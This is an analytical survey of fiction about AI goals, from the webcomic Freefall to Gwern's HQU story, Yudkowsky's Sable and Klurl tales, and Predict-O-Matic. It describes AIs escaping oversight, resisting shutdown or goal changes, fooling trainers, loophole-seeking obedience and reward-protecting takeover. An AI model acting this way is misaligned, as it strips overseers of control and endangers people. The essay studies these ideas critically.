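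The comparison slightly misrepresents human desires, since many people want wolves to flourish, and a machine that served them would protect wolves. It still holds for whatever people overlook or dislike. CelestAI used up inhabited planets for the same reason.

TV Tropes describes a later scene in which the robots are repairing everything, and Sam asks what will stop them from building over the whole planet. Helix, his robot assistant, answers that they will notice when supply outpaces demand and move on to other goals. Sam says he had never thought of consciousness as a safety feature. The robots stop because they want several things and place little value on a building that nobody needs. Consciousness doesn't seem to be what stops them, since a thermostat also turns off the heat when the room is warm enough.

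There is also a practical argument for letting robots decide things for themselves, which is that nobody can do enough calculation to make all the decisions for a vast number of beings. Stoddard (2022), in *Robot rights, practical autonomy and character-driven comedy*, traces this argument to the economist Ludwig von Mises. On Jean there are 11,250 robots for each human, so if every human spent eight hours a day giving orders, each robot would get about two and a half seconds of attention a day.

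Even direct orders give less control than they appear to. When the mayor orders Florence to stay in the pound, Florence starts building a fusion test reactor there, since nobody told her not to. Literal compliance usually harms the person who gives the order, but here the servant uses it to get some freedom. Another time, the mayor orders a terrified Florence to like and trust her, then asks whether that's better. Florence replies, "Emotionally, much better. Intellectually, I think I'm screaming." The order changes her feelings but not her opinion of being given it. This makes her more believable than a character who simply becomes loyal. It also makes her less useful to the mayor, because she still has good reason to look for a loophole despite her devotion.

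### "Gardener in the Dark"

The company keeps a program called "Gardener in the Dark" as a last resort in case the robots turn against people. It prunes much more than the natural process does. According to TV Tropes, it would cut away so much of a robot's neural circuits that the original personality would be gone. In the model, L would fall back to almost nothing. The robots would also be unable to do their jobs, and the colonists might well starve, because the planet can't yet support them without the robots.

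The robots haven't rebelled when the program is nearly released. Mr Kornada, who is running Ishiguro's department in his absence, has told a robot called Clippy to make him enormously rich within 30 days. Clippy plans to release a version of the program that will damage every robot on Jean and move all their money to divisions of the company that Kornada will have bought into just beforehand.

The deadline makes this plan more reasonable than it looks. Suppose the robots have savings of 100 million credits, and their work would bring Kornada 20 million a month. Over one month, stealing the savings brings in 100 million, while letting the robots work brings in only 20 million. Over six months the work is worth 120 million, so the theft is a mistake. An order that ends on day 30 gives Clippy no reason to count later earnings. The same fault ruined the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, although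 he wanted to stay in business.

Clippy isn't malicious either. It belongs to Ishiguro, and it accepts Kornada's orders because Kornada has convinced it that Ishiguro is dead. When Ishiguro comes back and hears what happened, he says in strip 2743 that Clippy is a good robot (Comicslate, *Freefall 2741*). One strip earlier, a colleague asks him what would happen if independent robots turned out to be unsafe, and he answers that the company would then have to make human extinction profitable.

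One robot, Blunt, argues for getting rid of all robots. It asks Sawtooth, another robot, whether a normal robot can intentionally harm a human. Sawtooth says it can, but only to prevent greater harm to other humans. Blunt then asks who decides what counts as greater harm, and points out that a majority of humans could order the robots to stop helping a minority. This is a good question, and Sawtooth has no answer to it. It also leads Blunt to a conclusion that instrumental convergence wouldn't predict, because an agent that wants only to keep humans safe has a reason not to survive if it decides that its own kind is the main danger.

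Florence sets out to stop the program, and wants three robot friends out of its reach in case she fails. Their safeguards would force them to stop her if they knew her plan, so she persuades them to switch off their own motors until midnight, and tells them where she is going only once the motors are off. The robots trust their present judgement over what their safeguards will make them do in ten minutes. Scott Alexander's Gandhi would need to restrain himself in a similar way before anyone offered him the first pill. Florence then uses the robots' profanity filter to block the word "Gardener".

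### Robots that protect their own existence

The robots in *Freefall* have elaborate rules about humans, but for a long time their only guideline for dealing with each other was "Protect your own existence." In strip 1193, in Comicslate's *Freefall 1191*, Sawtooth says they learned the hard way that nobody wants this to be a robot's first thought when it discovers the facilities building its replacement, especially if the robot's job is throwing asteroids.

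This follows from Asimov's laws. A robot's self-protection gives way to human safety and human orders, but not to the safety of other robots, because none of the laws mentions other robots. If a robot can protect itself by destroying a factory, without hurting or disobeying a human, the laws give it a reason to do so and no reason not to.

In the webcomic *Freefall*, robots from two factories once came close to war. Playing in the World Game reprints a review in which the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle mentions officials who try to provoke a robot war to get rich on the scrap. Florence works out what is going on when she learns that robots are taking other robots apart. According to TV Tropes, the battleground was so far from both factories that no robot could get there and back on one power pack, so many robots volunteered their packs to let a much smaller force make the trip. Somebody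 stopped the war in time, but that force could easily have wrecked one or both factories.

The guideline doesn't easily explain why robots donated their power packs. Suppose 1,000 robots on one side give up their packs, raising that side's chance of winning from 50% to 90%. Each pack adds about 0.04 percentage points. If losing power carries even a 1% risk of never being restarted, a robot that cared only about its own existence would keep its pack and hope that others donated theirs. The volunteers must have been protecting their factory, or robots like themselves. They had widened their goal without being told to, much as Asimov's Machines did.

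The robots now have orders not to harm one another. Blunt notices that these orders don't protect the factories that make robots, so it can attack a factory without breaking any rule.

### What thousands of strips can show about a changing mind

"Freefall" can show a character's goal changing gradually, whereas in a short story the change usually comes from one event, such as a pill or a new line of code. In strip 2536, Bowman asks Florence when she decided to turn against humans, and she says that she didn't. She has ignored the mayor and opposed Kornada, but she can't name a moment when she made that decision, and there may not have been one. Suppose the influence of her safeguards had fallen by 0.1% with each strip. The change from one strip to the next would be too small to notice, but by strip 2536 their influence would be down to 0.999^2536, or about 8%, of its original level.

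Much of Florence's change comes from living with Sam. When somebody remarks on her twisty thinking in strip 2144 (Comicslate, *Freefall 2144*, 2012), she answers that she has been around Sam for almost a month and that her new neural connections are probably shaped like a corkscrew. Sam also changes. In strip 855 he regrets letting short-term profit endanger his long-term goals, and Helix tells him he sounds like Florence. Stoddard (*Freefall*, 2014) points to an early strip in which Helix has learned from Sam that blind obedience to the law could lead robots to support a tyranny. More than ten years later, the plot puts the robots in that position.

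A long serial can also show which goals last. In strip 3852, in Comicslate's *Freefall 3851*, robots that used to be property are on their way to work at a space station. Asked what they want to be paid, they say they'll work for free, since saving humans is the highest achievement a robot can obtain. Then they learn that the station charges for electricity and living space, so they need wages to stay there and save anyone. Freedom has given them a new instrumental goal, earning money, without changing their final goal of saving humans, as the usual argument for goal stability would suggest.

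The slow pace is partly an illusion, though. Stanley took nearly 14 years to draw Florence's first month on Jean, so a change that readers watched over a decade took her a few weeks. Stanley also changed over those years, and some of what looks like Florence changing her mind may be a change in how he wrote her. In the early strips she insults Helix for being slow, and Sam is a much smaller crook than he later becomes. Vinge could go back and add the Skroderiders' carts to his novel, but Stanley's early strips were already on the web.

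### Felix and the utility monster

Maximising human happiness may not serve all humans. In a strip of Zach Weinersmith's webcomic "Saturday Morning Breakfast Cereal", a society maximises happiness, and a man called Felix can be far happier than anyone else, so everybody else ends up working to please him.

The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Each sacrifice people make for the monster adds more to its happiness than it takes from theirs, so anyone who wants the greatest sum of happiness must keep giving it more. Suppose ten people have a happiness of 5 each and Felix has 1,000. If each of the ten gives up 4, and Felix gains 10 from each sacrifice, the total rises from 1,050 to 1,110 and the average from about 95 to about 101. As long as the same eleven people exist, whatever maximises the total also maximises the average,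 and both goals favour enslaving the ten.

The two rules come apart when a machine can also decide who exists:

| Who exists | Total happiness | Average happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Felix and the ten | 1,050 | About 95 |
| Felix alone | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two Felixes and the ten | 2,050 | About 171 |
| Two Felixes alone | 2,000 | 1,000 |

A machine that maximises the average would kill the ten, even if they took up no resources and enjoyed their lives, because they pull the average down. Once Felix was alone, the machine would have no reason to make a second Felix. A machine that maximises the total would start copying Felix at once and wouldn't stop. Killing the ten would by itself lower the total by 50. But they need food and space, and if those could support one more Felix, the machine would give up 50 to gain 1,000.

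The first machine would have no reason to murder the ten if it had to average over everyone who was alive at the start and count the dead as 0. Killing them would then give 1,000/11, or about 91, which is less than 95. This change wouldn't prevent the slavery, because nobody has to die for it.

This depends on Felix never having enough. Most people get less happiness from a fourth dinner than from the first, which is why maximising happiness normally favours sharing things out. No known human is like Felix, but an artificial mind might be if somebody built it that way. Under a rule of maximising happiness, anyone who could alter their own mind would also have a reason to become like Felix. Pretending would be even easier, since the machine has to work out how happy people are from what they say and do.

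### Two machines called Turry

"Seed", a webcomic by Said P. that began in 2018, is about Emma, a lonely teenager who comes to rely on an AI. Comics Beat describes her as at odds with her mother, estranged from her father and worried about a grandfather in a coma. After an argument with her mother, she downloads Turry, a chatbot whose description reads "I listen."

Turry helps Emma with some small problems, then turns violent and almost kills a rival of hers without her knowledge. In *Cyberpunk Webtoons*, York calls Turry a master manipulator and compares the relationship to a toxic friendship. When Emma tries to warn people, they dismiss her as an ignorant child. If Turry wants to stay hidden, Emma is an excellent choice of friend, because she needs somebody to talk to and nobody believes her.

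It is harder to say what else Turry wants. Its early help could come from a machine that cares about Emma or from one that needs her for something. Hurting Emma's rival doesn't show which, because a devoted friend with no idea of right and wrong might do the same. Later, Emma explains consciousness to Turry and why it should care about right and wrong, and it begins to learn. Its motives look rather human here. An explanation can teach a machine what people mean by "wrong", but if Turry starts to care as a result, it must already have cared about something the explanation could appeal to, perhaps Emma's good opinion.

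The writer Tim Urban had told a story about a different machine called Turry in 2015, on his blog "Wait But Why". His Turry, a version of the paperclip maximiser, is a robotic arm whose job is to practise writing a friendly advertising note by hand. It becomes superintelligent, kills everyone and goes on writing notes. Nobody could talk this Turry out of it, because it needs no friends and the notes are all it wants.

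### "Hob"

"Hob" is the longest storyline from Aaron Diaz's webcomic "Dresden Codak" described in Gizmodo's *The misanthropic cyborg girl to lead you through the Singularity*. A robot and a group of time travellers arrive from a future beyond Vinge's Singularity. They meet Kimiko Ross, a brilliant young woman who gets on badly with people and longs for that future. Technology there caters to people's every whim, but some of them have destroyed the paradise it gave them.

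In this story, the people use others more than the machines do. Kimiko wants the robot because it could advance human technology, and she is willing to risk global destruction for that. Her choice fits a simple expected-utility calculation. If she values the present world at 10, the future she wants at 1,000 and destruction at 0, she should take any gamble with more than a 1% chance of success. Most people would recognise the goal of the machines that look after everyone in that future as kind, but would find Kimiko's goal much harder to share, even though she is human.

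## Since 2019: stories about minds whose goals come from training

In "Friendship Is Optimal", Hanna gives CelestAI its goal in a few words, and one badly chosen phrase causes much of the harm. Engineers instead train modern AI systems, starting with a network of adjustable numbers. Many times over, they have the network attempt a task, score the result, and change the numbers to make behaviour that scored well more likely. They choose the scoring rule, but nobody writes a goal into the system, so it could end up with any goal that produced good scores during training.

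Since about 2019, many stories about alien goals have started from the premise that a mind's goals come from training. In these stories, the makers can reward exactly what they want and still get a machine with a different goal, whereas the Midas story works only because he words his wish badly.

In 2021, Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues produced a small real example. They trained an AI agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still ran skilfully to the end, often ignoring the coin on the way. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not favour either goal.

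Suppose instead that the coin is somewhere else in 10 of 1,000 training levels. An agent that always goes right would collect about 990 coins, and one that looks for the coin would collect 1,000, so training slightly favours the second. But the engineers have to think of moving the coin, and the stories are mostly about differences nobody thought to test.

### A predictor that changes what it predicts

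Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (October 2019) is about a machine trained only to predict. Such a design, which researchers call an oracle AI, answers questions about the world without pursuing goals of its own. Although this sounds much safer than a paperclip maximiser, people act on the machine's answers, so its predictions can affect what happens. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* quotes the story's warning: "If it says stocks will rise, they'll rise."

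*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) defines a self-fulfilling prediction, or fixed point, as one that matches what the forecaster believes will happen given that it has made that prediction. There can be several. Suppose a machine publishes the chance that a bank will fail this month. If the figure is below 50%, customers leave their money in the bank, which then has a 10% chance of failing. If the figure is 50% or more, they rush to withdraw their money, and the chance is 99%. The machine could publish either 10% or 99% and be correct.

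Suppose its makers score it by squared error, the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it doesn't. A correct forecast p then has an expected error of p(1 − p):

| Published chance of failure | Actual chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.0099 |

The machine scores better by ruining the bank, because a bank run is easier to predict than an ordinary month. Demski takes this to an extreme with George Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face for ever, a future that would be easy to forecast.

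The best-scoring forecast may not even be honest. Suppose drivers avoid a road if the machine gives a 50% or higher chance of a traffic jam, so that the real chance falls to 10%, and crowd onto it otherwise, so that the real chance is 90%. No forecast can match the real chance. Publishing 50% gives the lowest expected squared error, 0.25, even though, by the machine's own calculation, the real chance will then be 10%. Squared error is a strictly proper scoring rule. As *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) explains, under such rules an honest forecast gets the best expected score when the forecast can't affect the result.

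All this assumes a machine that looks for the lowest error, and training may not produce one. A mathematician in the story points out that training only moves the machine's answers closer to what happened. It doesn't reward the machine for choosing an answer that makes the world easier to predict. Demski later wrote that he didn't endorse any of the characters' views and was very uncertain himself.

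John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that the machine wouldn't necessarily recognise the Predict-O-Matic in its model of the world as itself. People have brains but must study neuroscience to learn how brains work, and the machine might know just as little about itself. It also can't base a forecast on what it is about to forecast, because it hasn't made that forecast yet. Lukas Finnveden replied that whether the machine learns to make self-fulfilling forecasts depends on how it is trained. If the engineers keep training it on events that its forecasts have influenced, versions that happen to make self-fulfilling forecasts will have lower errors, and training will favour them. If they train it only on records it couldn't affect and then stop, it probably won't learn to make them.

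Finnveden's distinction seems right, though *Joint Scoring Rules* warns that a model trained on old records might still start to influence events once it has learned that it can. Demski added a case that needs no strategy and is much less serious than Orwell's boot, but much more likely. Suppose a woman goes running on 60% of mornings. The machine forecasts a run every day, and half the time she does what it forecasts instead of following her habit. She now runs on 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80% of mornings. If 80% becomes her habit and this happens again, she will run on 90%. The forecasts become more accurate although neither she nor the machine is trying to make them accurate.

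### A model that reads about Clippy

In *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, Gwern Branwen's 2022 story, a company trains an AI called HQU on a huge range of games and tasks and rewards it for success. HQU also learns to predict text, which makes it good at imitating whoever wrote a passage. It then reads an old web page about Clippy, a treacherous AI that wants paperclips. The company had removed politically sensitive material from the training data, but its list of terms to filter didn't include "paperclip".

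HQU notices that its own history resembles Clippy's. It puts the chance that it is Clippy at 0.001%, but Clippy would gain permanent control of its own reward, which is worth so much to HQU that even this small chance affects its choices. It begins to act a little more like Clippy, then takes these actions as evidence that it is Clippy. The probability p reaches 0.1%, and its log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), are rising by one unit an hour. With natural logarithms, p would reach 50% in about seven more hours. HQU then escapes from the company's computers, gathers money and computing power, and within a month has destroyed humanity to keep its reward safe.

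HQU's first Clippy-like actions are weaker evidence that it is Clippy than it believes. It took them because there was a small chance that it was Clippy, so it would have taken them either way. Similarly, a man who buys an umbrella because there is a 10% chance of rain shouldn't treat the umbrella as a sign that it will rain. A careful reasoner would have left the probability unchanged, but a system that predicts text might well fall into this loop, because once a passage has started in a villain's voice, the most likely next line is villainous. The step is therefore believable if HQU is mainly an imitator, and much less so if it is mainly a planner. Researchers later tested real models for this kind of imitation.

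It is also unclear why HQU needs Clippy. HQU already knows that its reward is a piece of software and that its makers wouldn't approve of tampering with it, but it doesn't care about their approval. A machine that wanted reward could work out the rest without a villain to copy. However, training with rewards doesn't always produce a machine that wants reward. The CoinRun agent earned plenty of reward, but it learned to move to the right. In Branwen's story, the session in which HQU escapes ends with a reward of zero, so further training would have discouraged the escape. But that training can't reach the copy that has already left.

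HQU makes one big mistake by acting quickly when lying low for years would have been safer. It assumes that its makers are watching closely and may already have noticed its escape, but the researcher in charge is asleep and about to sleep through his alarm.

### The blob and the button

Two online comics explain training to beginners. In one of them, *Demystifying “Alignment” through a Comic*, a human trains a sugar-seeking blob by watching its attempts and keeping the versions that make the most progress. In an early version of the comic, the blob bites off a finger to stop someone from pressing a button.

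A teacher who planned to use the comic in a class expected students to ask why a blob clever enough to change its strategies doesn't decide to want money or power. It may well want money to buy sugar, but it would need a reason to want money *instead* of sugar, and all its reasons are about sugar, just as Gandhi's reasons for refusing the pill are about not killing people. More training could still change what the blob wants without its agreement, but only if the human notices that something is wrong.

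Another reader thought the human would notice if the blob started studying the buttons, and could stop keeping the versions that did. A simple trick, such as standing in front of the sugar, might arise by accident and fool the human, but an elaborate deception would need many steps. If it takes ten steps and each has a one in ten chance of appearing by accident, all ten will appear together about once in ten billion attempts. This argument is strong for a blob that gets all its abilities from this training, but weaker for a system that has already learned to plan, because such a system can put the steps together by thinking. The comic's author has since rejected several of the comic's assumptions and keeps it online as a record of an earlier view.

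In the other comic, people train a machine by pressing a button when they dislike what it does. It later kills a scientist and turns the solar system into a defence for the button. One reader, who had spent 23 years in a laboratory that studies how brains learn, couldn't work out why the machine did this. The artist replied that it had never cared about humans, only about the button, and that after its release it behaves as if the button were still there.

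But "caring about the button" could mean several things, and training wouldn't tell them apart:

| What the machine wants | While people can press the button | After someone destroys the button |
|---|---|---|
| People to be satisfied | It does good work | It goes on doing good work |
| Nobody to press the button | It does good work | It has nothing left to do |
| Nobody to change its goals | It does good work | It watches for other ways to change them |

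A machine that only wanted to keep the button from being pressed could melt it down, which would take far less effort than fortifying the solar system. It would need the fortress only if it could never be sure enough that the button was gone, like Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its paperclips. A machine that protects its goals fits the ending better. The confused reader made a similar point. Most training shouldn't bother a machine, since learning more facts helps it get what it wants, but it has a reason to resist training that would change its goals.

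The artist also argued that a neural network doesn't learn its final goal, because training only improves its solution to a fixed equation. The CoinRun agent is a counterexample, because its equation rewarded reaching the coin but the agent learned to go right.

### The analogy with evolution

Evolution is the usual example of a process that rewards one thing and produces minds that want another. Genes spread if they lead to more surviving descendants, but very few people want as many descendants as possible. They want things such as food, sex and company, which led their ancestors to have surviving descendants. With contraception, people can have sex without having children. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the example of sucralose, a sweetener that people enjoy although it provides no useful energy. Someone who knew only that evolution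 had rewarded our ancestors for finding energy would hardly have predicted that people would enjoy sucralose.

The best argument for the analogy is that human evolution really happened. Selection produced a general intelligence whose goals differ from what selection rewarded, and the difference became obvious only after people had changed their surroundings. An AI that invents new technology would also change its surroundings.

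The best argument against it is that engineers have advantages evolution lacked. They can score each answer, whereas evolution worked only through who left descendants. They can also test a system in strange situations and train it again. Our ancestors had no concept of a gene, so evolution couldn't simply attach a desire to that concept. A model that has read a great deal of human writing already has a concept of honesty or of following instructions, and training may only need to strengthen it.

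People also haven't done badly at passing on their genes, since there are more than eight billion of us. One reader of Yudkowsky's fiction suggested that humanity would in some sense win if AI served it as well as humans have served their DNA. The comparison is less comforting given that birth rates have fallen below replacement level in many countries as people have gained control over reproduction.

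The middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a story about Sable, an AI built by the company Galvanic. Training has left Sable with preferences its makers didn't intend. While Galvanic has it working on hard mathematics problems, it reasons in a form people can't easily read, and concludes that it could get more of what it wants outside the company's control. It escapes, becomes more capable in secret, and eventually causes human extinction.

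Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer the details as a forecast. They compare the situation to a game of chess against a much stronger player, where you can expect to lose without knowing how. The comparison works only if Sable, like a chess player, has goals that conflict with ours and plans far ahead to achieve them. Training might instead leave a machine with something more like a set of habits. The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal, but it never tried to stop anyone from closing the game. But companies want AI that can carry out long projects, and training for those should favour planning.

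### Two machines argue about humans

Yudkowsky's "On Fleshling Safety" (October 2025) puts humans in the AI's place. Two robots, Klurl and Trapaucius, whose names echo the inventors' in Lem's *The Cyberiad*, argue about creatures on a distant planet. Trapaucius started life there with a simple self-copying chemical. When he last visited, 20,000 years ago, the creatures were chipping stones into axes. He now expects them to accept him as their creator, let him rewrite their goals and give him half of their precious metals. As the argument goes on, he raises that to nine-tenths.

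His reasoning has some basis. Robot parents always build their children to accept correction, a trait the story calls "korrigibility". Natural selection has a similar reason to make children listen to their parents, who know about dangers such as cliffs, and Trapaucius has seen children do so. He concludes that, as the ultimate parent, he should get the most obedience of all. Klurl answers that listening to parents sometimes could also come from other motives, such as love, respect or a habit of imitation. Any of these could look like obedience at home but lead to quite different behaviour when a stranger lands and asks for iridium. The CoinRun researchers had the same problem telling "get the coin" from "go right".

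Trapaucius keeps finding new reasons why evolution might favour obedience. Klurl agrees that they count for something and asks how much. Suppose obedience is r times as likely as each rival motive, and there are n rivals:

chance of obedience = r / (r + n)

If r is 10 and there are 1,000 rivals, the chance of obedience is about 1%. If r is a trillion and there are only ten rivals, obedience is almost certain. The chance depends on how strong the reason to expect obedience is, so a vague reason isn't enough.

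Klurl also gives an example of how hopeful guesses about evolution go wrong. Foxes that eat too many rabbits will starve, so a sensible designer would make them hold back when rabbits are scarce. But a fox that holds back leaves more food for foxes that don't, so greed spreads. When experimenters favoured groups that grew slowly, individuals began eating one another's young. Michael Wade found something like this in real flour beetles in the 1970s.

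Few AI optimists would defend Trapaucius's view that obedience is the natural way for any mind to think. One reader gave a better version of their case. Engineers train a model to follow instructions, and human writing has already given it the idea of following instructions, so that idea may have few serious rivals. The result may not need to be exact either. Newton's law of gravity is slightly wrong, but it is accurate enough to land a spacecraft on the Moon. In terms of the formula, the optimists think r is large, n is small and some of the rivals would be harmless. Nobody knows the numbers. Klurl would probably reply that a very powerful AI would meet situations much stranger than a trip to the Moon.

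When the robots arrive, they find that the planet is Earth and that the creatures have nuclear weapons. They seize a woman, Karissa Sivar, to ask how to make humans obey. To build a lie detector, they order her to answer some questions truthfully and others falsely. She tenses her muscles and raises her voice each time they order her to lie, and later lies to them without doing so. The detector has learned to recognise her acting. Trapaucius trusts it, making the same sort of mistake as the people who trained the CoinRun agent. The robots also had a program pick an intelligent human who was unlikely to panic, and so ended up with someone who had spent years imagining how to fool a mind reader.

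Some readers complained that Yudkowsky had helped Klurl by using known history. Klurl happens to mention love and respect as possible motives and to worry about nuclear weapons, on a planet that turns out to be Earth. One reader imagined an argument about a random number generator, in which one person fears that the next number will be 8,888,888,888, the other gives silly reasons why it won't be, and then it is. The fear was unjustified even though it came true and the reasons against it were silly.

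Another reader defended the story by arguing that Klurl never claims to know what the creatures will be like, only that Trapaucius has no grounds for ruling so much out. Using real humans also avoids relying on invented evidence, because nobody can object that such creatures are impossible. This is a fair defence of the argument about motives, since a single real example proves that something is possible. But it doesn't show how worried Klurl should have been before he arrived. If only one planet in a thousand produced nuclear weapons so quickly, Yudkowsky could still have set his story on that one, and Klurl would have looked just as wise.

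### Humans who serve ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer sets aside the worry that training will produce the wrong goal. He supposes that ants have somehow made humans follow the ants' instructions exactly, and describes the results in short imaginary memoirs by the humans.

| What the humans do for the ants | What happens |
|---|---|
| Only tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges | They never study disease, and colonies die out |
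| Whatever gives them the most satisfaction from killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies |
| Only give information | They can tell ants where food is, but can't explain infection |
| Study freely, but take only actions that ants recognise | They lead infected ants away, but may not use a fungicide |
| Anything that leaves anthills as they are | They fill the galaxy with humans who protect the anthills |
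| Whatever ants would want if they understood more | A council argues about what that is |

His strongest argument uses the anteater farms and the fungicide. The ants could never have thought of anteater farms, so they couldn't have forbidden them by name. They could forbid every action they don't understand, but this would also rule out the fungicide. A superintelligence may have options that are just as far beyond us, and any rule strict enough to exclude the terrible ones might exclude the best ones too.

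A human can partly avoid this by judging results. Most patients don't understand how a fungicide works, but they know they want to survive. In the expected utility formula, an agent assigns utilities to outcomes, which it can do without understanding the actions that lead to them. People, unlike ants, can also ask questions about things they don't understand. Judging results works for disease, but it helps less when the outcomes themselves are strange. In the last case in the table, the humans accelerate some ants to nearly the speed of light because they have decided that ants would probably enjoy watching other colonies develop quickly. It isn't clear that ants have any preference about this.

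Conitzer accepts that the analogy is imperfect, since humans and ants both evolved, whereas people build AI. He also suggests that many alignment researchers may be thinking of AI that is less far above us than we are above ants. His argument is much weaker for such AI, which could explain most of its options to us.

### A machine that grants people's fears

In *positive feedback only*, a 2026 story that its author wrote with the AI model Claude, the designers again choose the machine's goal, but they go wrong in the same way as the CoinRun researchers. An alien species builds a superintelligence to "make reality conform, where possible, to what thinking beings would have it be", and it infers what they want from what they imagine. The aliens test it thoroughly, but only on themselves, and for them the method is reliable because they learn mainly from pleasant thoughts and picture unpleasant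 things only briefly, while solving a problem.

Then it finds humans. A researcher spends an afternoon imagining an email that rejects her grant application, and the next week she gets one. A scientist discovers that the effect is strongest when many people imagine the same thing, and his paper makes the cosmology of a tabletop wargame famous. Within nine months, the game's four hostile gods are real. Warnings make the gods stronger, because everyone who reads a warning pictures them.

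This is a concrete version of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described, because the machine's assumption about how minds work is true of one species and false of another. But the machine has evidence against its assumption. The researcher presumably worked hard on her application, and people who imagine a car crash usually put on a seat belt. A machine that could check its assumption against what people do would soon find the mistake. The makers must have fixed the assumption so firmly that no evidence could change it. In the story, they did this because they thought it was a property of all minds, not an assumption.

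The narrator says that nobody can explain the mistake to the machine, because it treats every explanation as another wish. That seems right, but people could make a wish deliberately. If enough of them spent their evenings picturing the four gods gone and the machine quietly switching itself off, it ought to do as they imagined. The people in the story try only a weaker version of this, making films with happy endings and trying not to picture anything too clearly.

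## Since 2007: the dispute over whether stories are evidence

In 2007 Yudkowsky, who later wrote several of the best-known of these stories, thought that reading one shouldn't change anybody's mind about real machines, because the events in it never happened. More than half the time he brought up advanced AI, the first thing he heard was a comparison with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He objected to treating events in a story as observations of the world in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*.

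### Why a film is a bad place to start

Storytellers have to entertain people. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's remark that we don't see films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning, although this may be much more probable than heroes defeating an army of robots. Studios would make films about robot uprisings whether or not robots were dangerous. Suppose they have a 95% chance of making one if the danger is real and a 94% chance if it isn't. Someone who put the probability of danger at 10% before hearing about the film should raise it to 10.1%.

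Stories also don't give probabilities, so correcting for Hollywood's taste in endings wouldn't solve the problem. Yudkowsky imagines a novelist who tries to include them, writing that the hero boards an alien ship with a titanium Space Sword (30% probability), an iron crowbar (20%) or a black discus from the ruins of Stonehenge (45%). A forecaster has to write more or less like this, but a novelist has to choose one weapon to continue the story.

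The details then make the story more convincing and less likely to come true. Suppose a film shows a future in which an army builds the first very capable machine, gives it nuclear weapons, sees it become conscious overnight, fails to switch it off, and fights it for decades. Someone might reasonably give each of these details a 70% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all five come true is:

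0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

Although each step in the film sounds likely, the odds against all of them happening are about five to one. The chance is higher if the details tend to occur together, but it can't exceed 70%.

Yudkowsky mainly objects that the film puts this one combination into people's heads before anything supports it. Ten yes-or-no questions about the future have 1,024 possible combinations of answers. To narrow these honestly to four, someone has to answer eight of the questions, which leaves only two. Most of the work is therefore in narrowing the possibilities, and a person who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* skips that step.

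The question also shapes the discussion that follows. People who start from *The Matrix* argue about who would win a war between humans and machines, and forget to ask what other kinds of mind people could build. Yudkowsky once caught himself arguing from fiction in this way. Someone had argued that brain implants wouldn't make people much more intelligent, citing Tunç Blumenthal, a technologically advanced but not very powerful traveller in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime*. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending the abilities of a man who didn't exist. At most, the character is a clue to what Vinge expected, and Vinge may have weakened him to suit the plot.

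### Insight without evidence

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, replied in 2010 in *Fictional evidence vs fictional insight*. He agrees that fiction provides little evidence, but he credits Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* with several insights that greatly influenced his life. Insight is useful to people because, unlike a perfect reasoner, they haven't worked out everything that follows from what they already know. They can therefore learn something without observing anything new. One of Dai's readers compares this to proving that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Someone who thinks of supposing that there are finitely many and deriving a contradiction has learned something without seeing any new numbers.

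According to Dai, the most useful kind of insight is a possibility that deserves some probability but that a reader had never considered, and so would have given none. Yudkowsky worries instead about viewers who give the film's future much more than 17%.

Dai asks whether people can learn to pick out the insights in a story and ignore the distractions. One way to try is to keep only the premises about the agent and its situation, and check whether the conclusion still follows without the plot.

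Dick's "Autofac" passes this test. The network stops only when others can replace its output, and it controls the equipment they would need, so it won't stop. The same would be true of a network that supplied electricity, because the reasoning doesn't depend on the delivery trucks, the war or the men who smash the cartons.

*Terminator 2* fails the test, at least if the conclusion is that a brave family could hold out against a machine like Skynet. Skynet wants John Connor dead and sends the T-1000, a shape-shifting robot, back in time to kill him. The robot chases the boy for most of the film. One of Dai's readers first got the idea of an efficient goal-directed agent from the T-1000, but points out that Skynet could have sent a 100-megaton bomb, or killed Connor as a baby. Without the demands of the plot, the premises suggest that Connor would die. The film's explanation that Skynet attacks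 to avoid being switched off does better, since almost any goal gives a machine a reason to prevent that. The test therefore applies to single steps in a story, and the same film can pass on some steps and fail on others.

Passing the test shows only that the conclusion follows from the premises. Dick's story isn't evidence about whether an engineer would ever write the network's shutdown rule. Yudkowsky could also say, correctly, that once the plot is removed, only the argument supports the conclusion. But somebody had to think of the argument, and Dick did so while writing the story.

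Another of Dai's readers thought that in a sane world people would get such ideas from serious analysis of the future, and that this was the difference between *The Terminator* and the paperclip maximiser. But the maximiser is as fictional as Skynet. Bostrom didn't have to attract a film audience, so he could leave out everything his argument didn't need.

A reader of *Learning from counterfactuals* proposes the looser rule that we may treat fictional evidence exactly like real evidence as long as we keep track of what it is about. By this rule, *Terminator 2* is excellent evidence about Skynet but no evidence about the Pentagon's computers. The rule is sound, but people can forget to apply it, as Yudkowsky did in his argument about Tunç despite having written an essay on the mistake.

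### Noessel's survey of AI on screen

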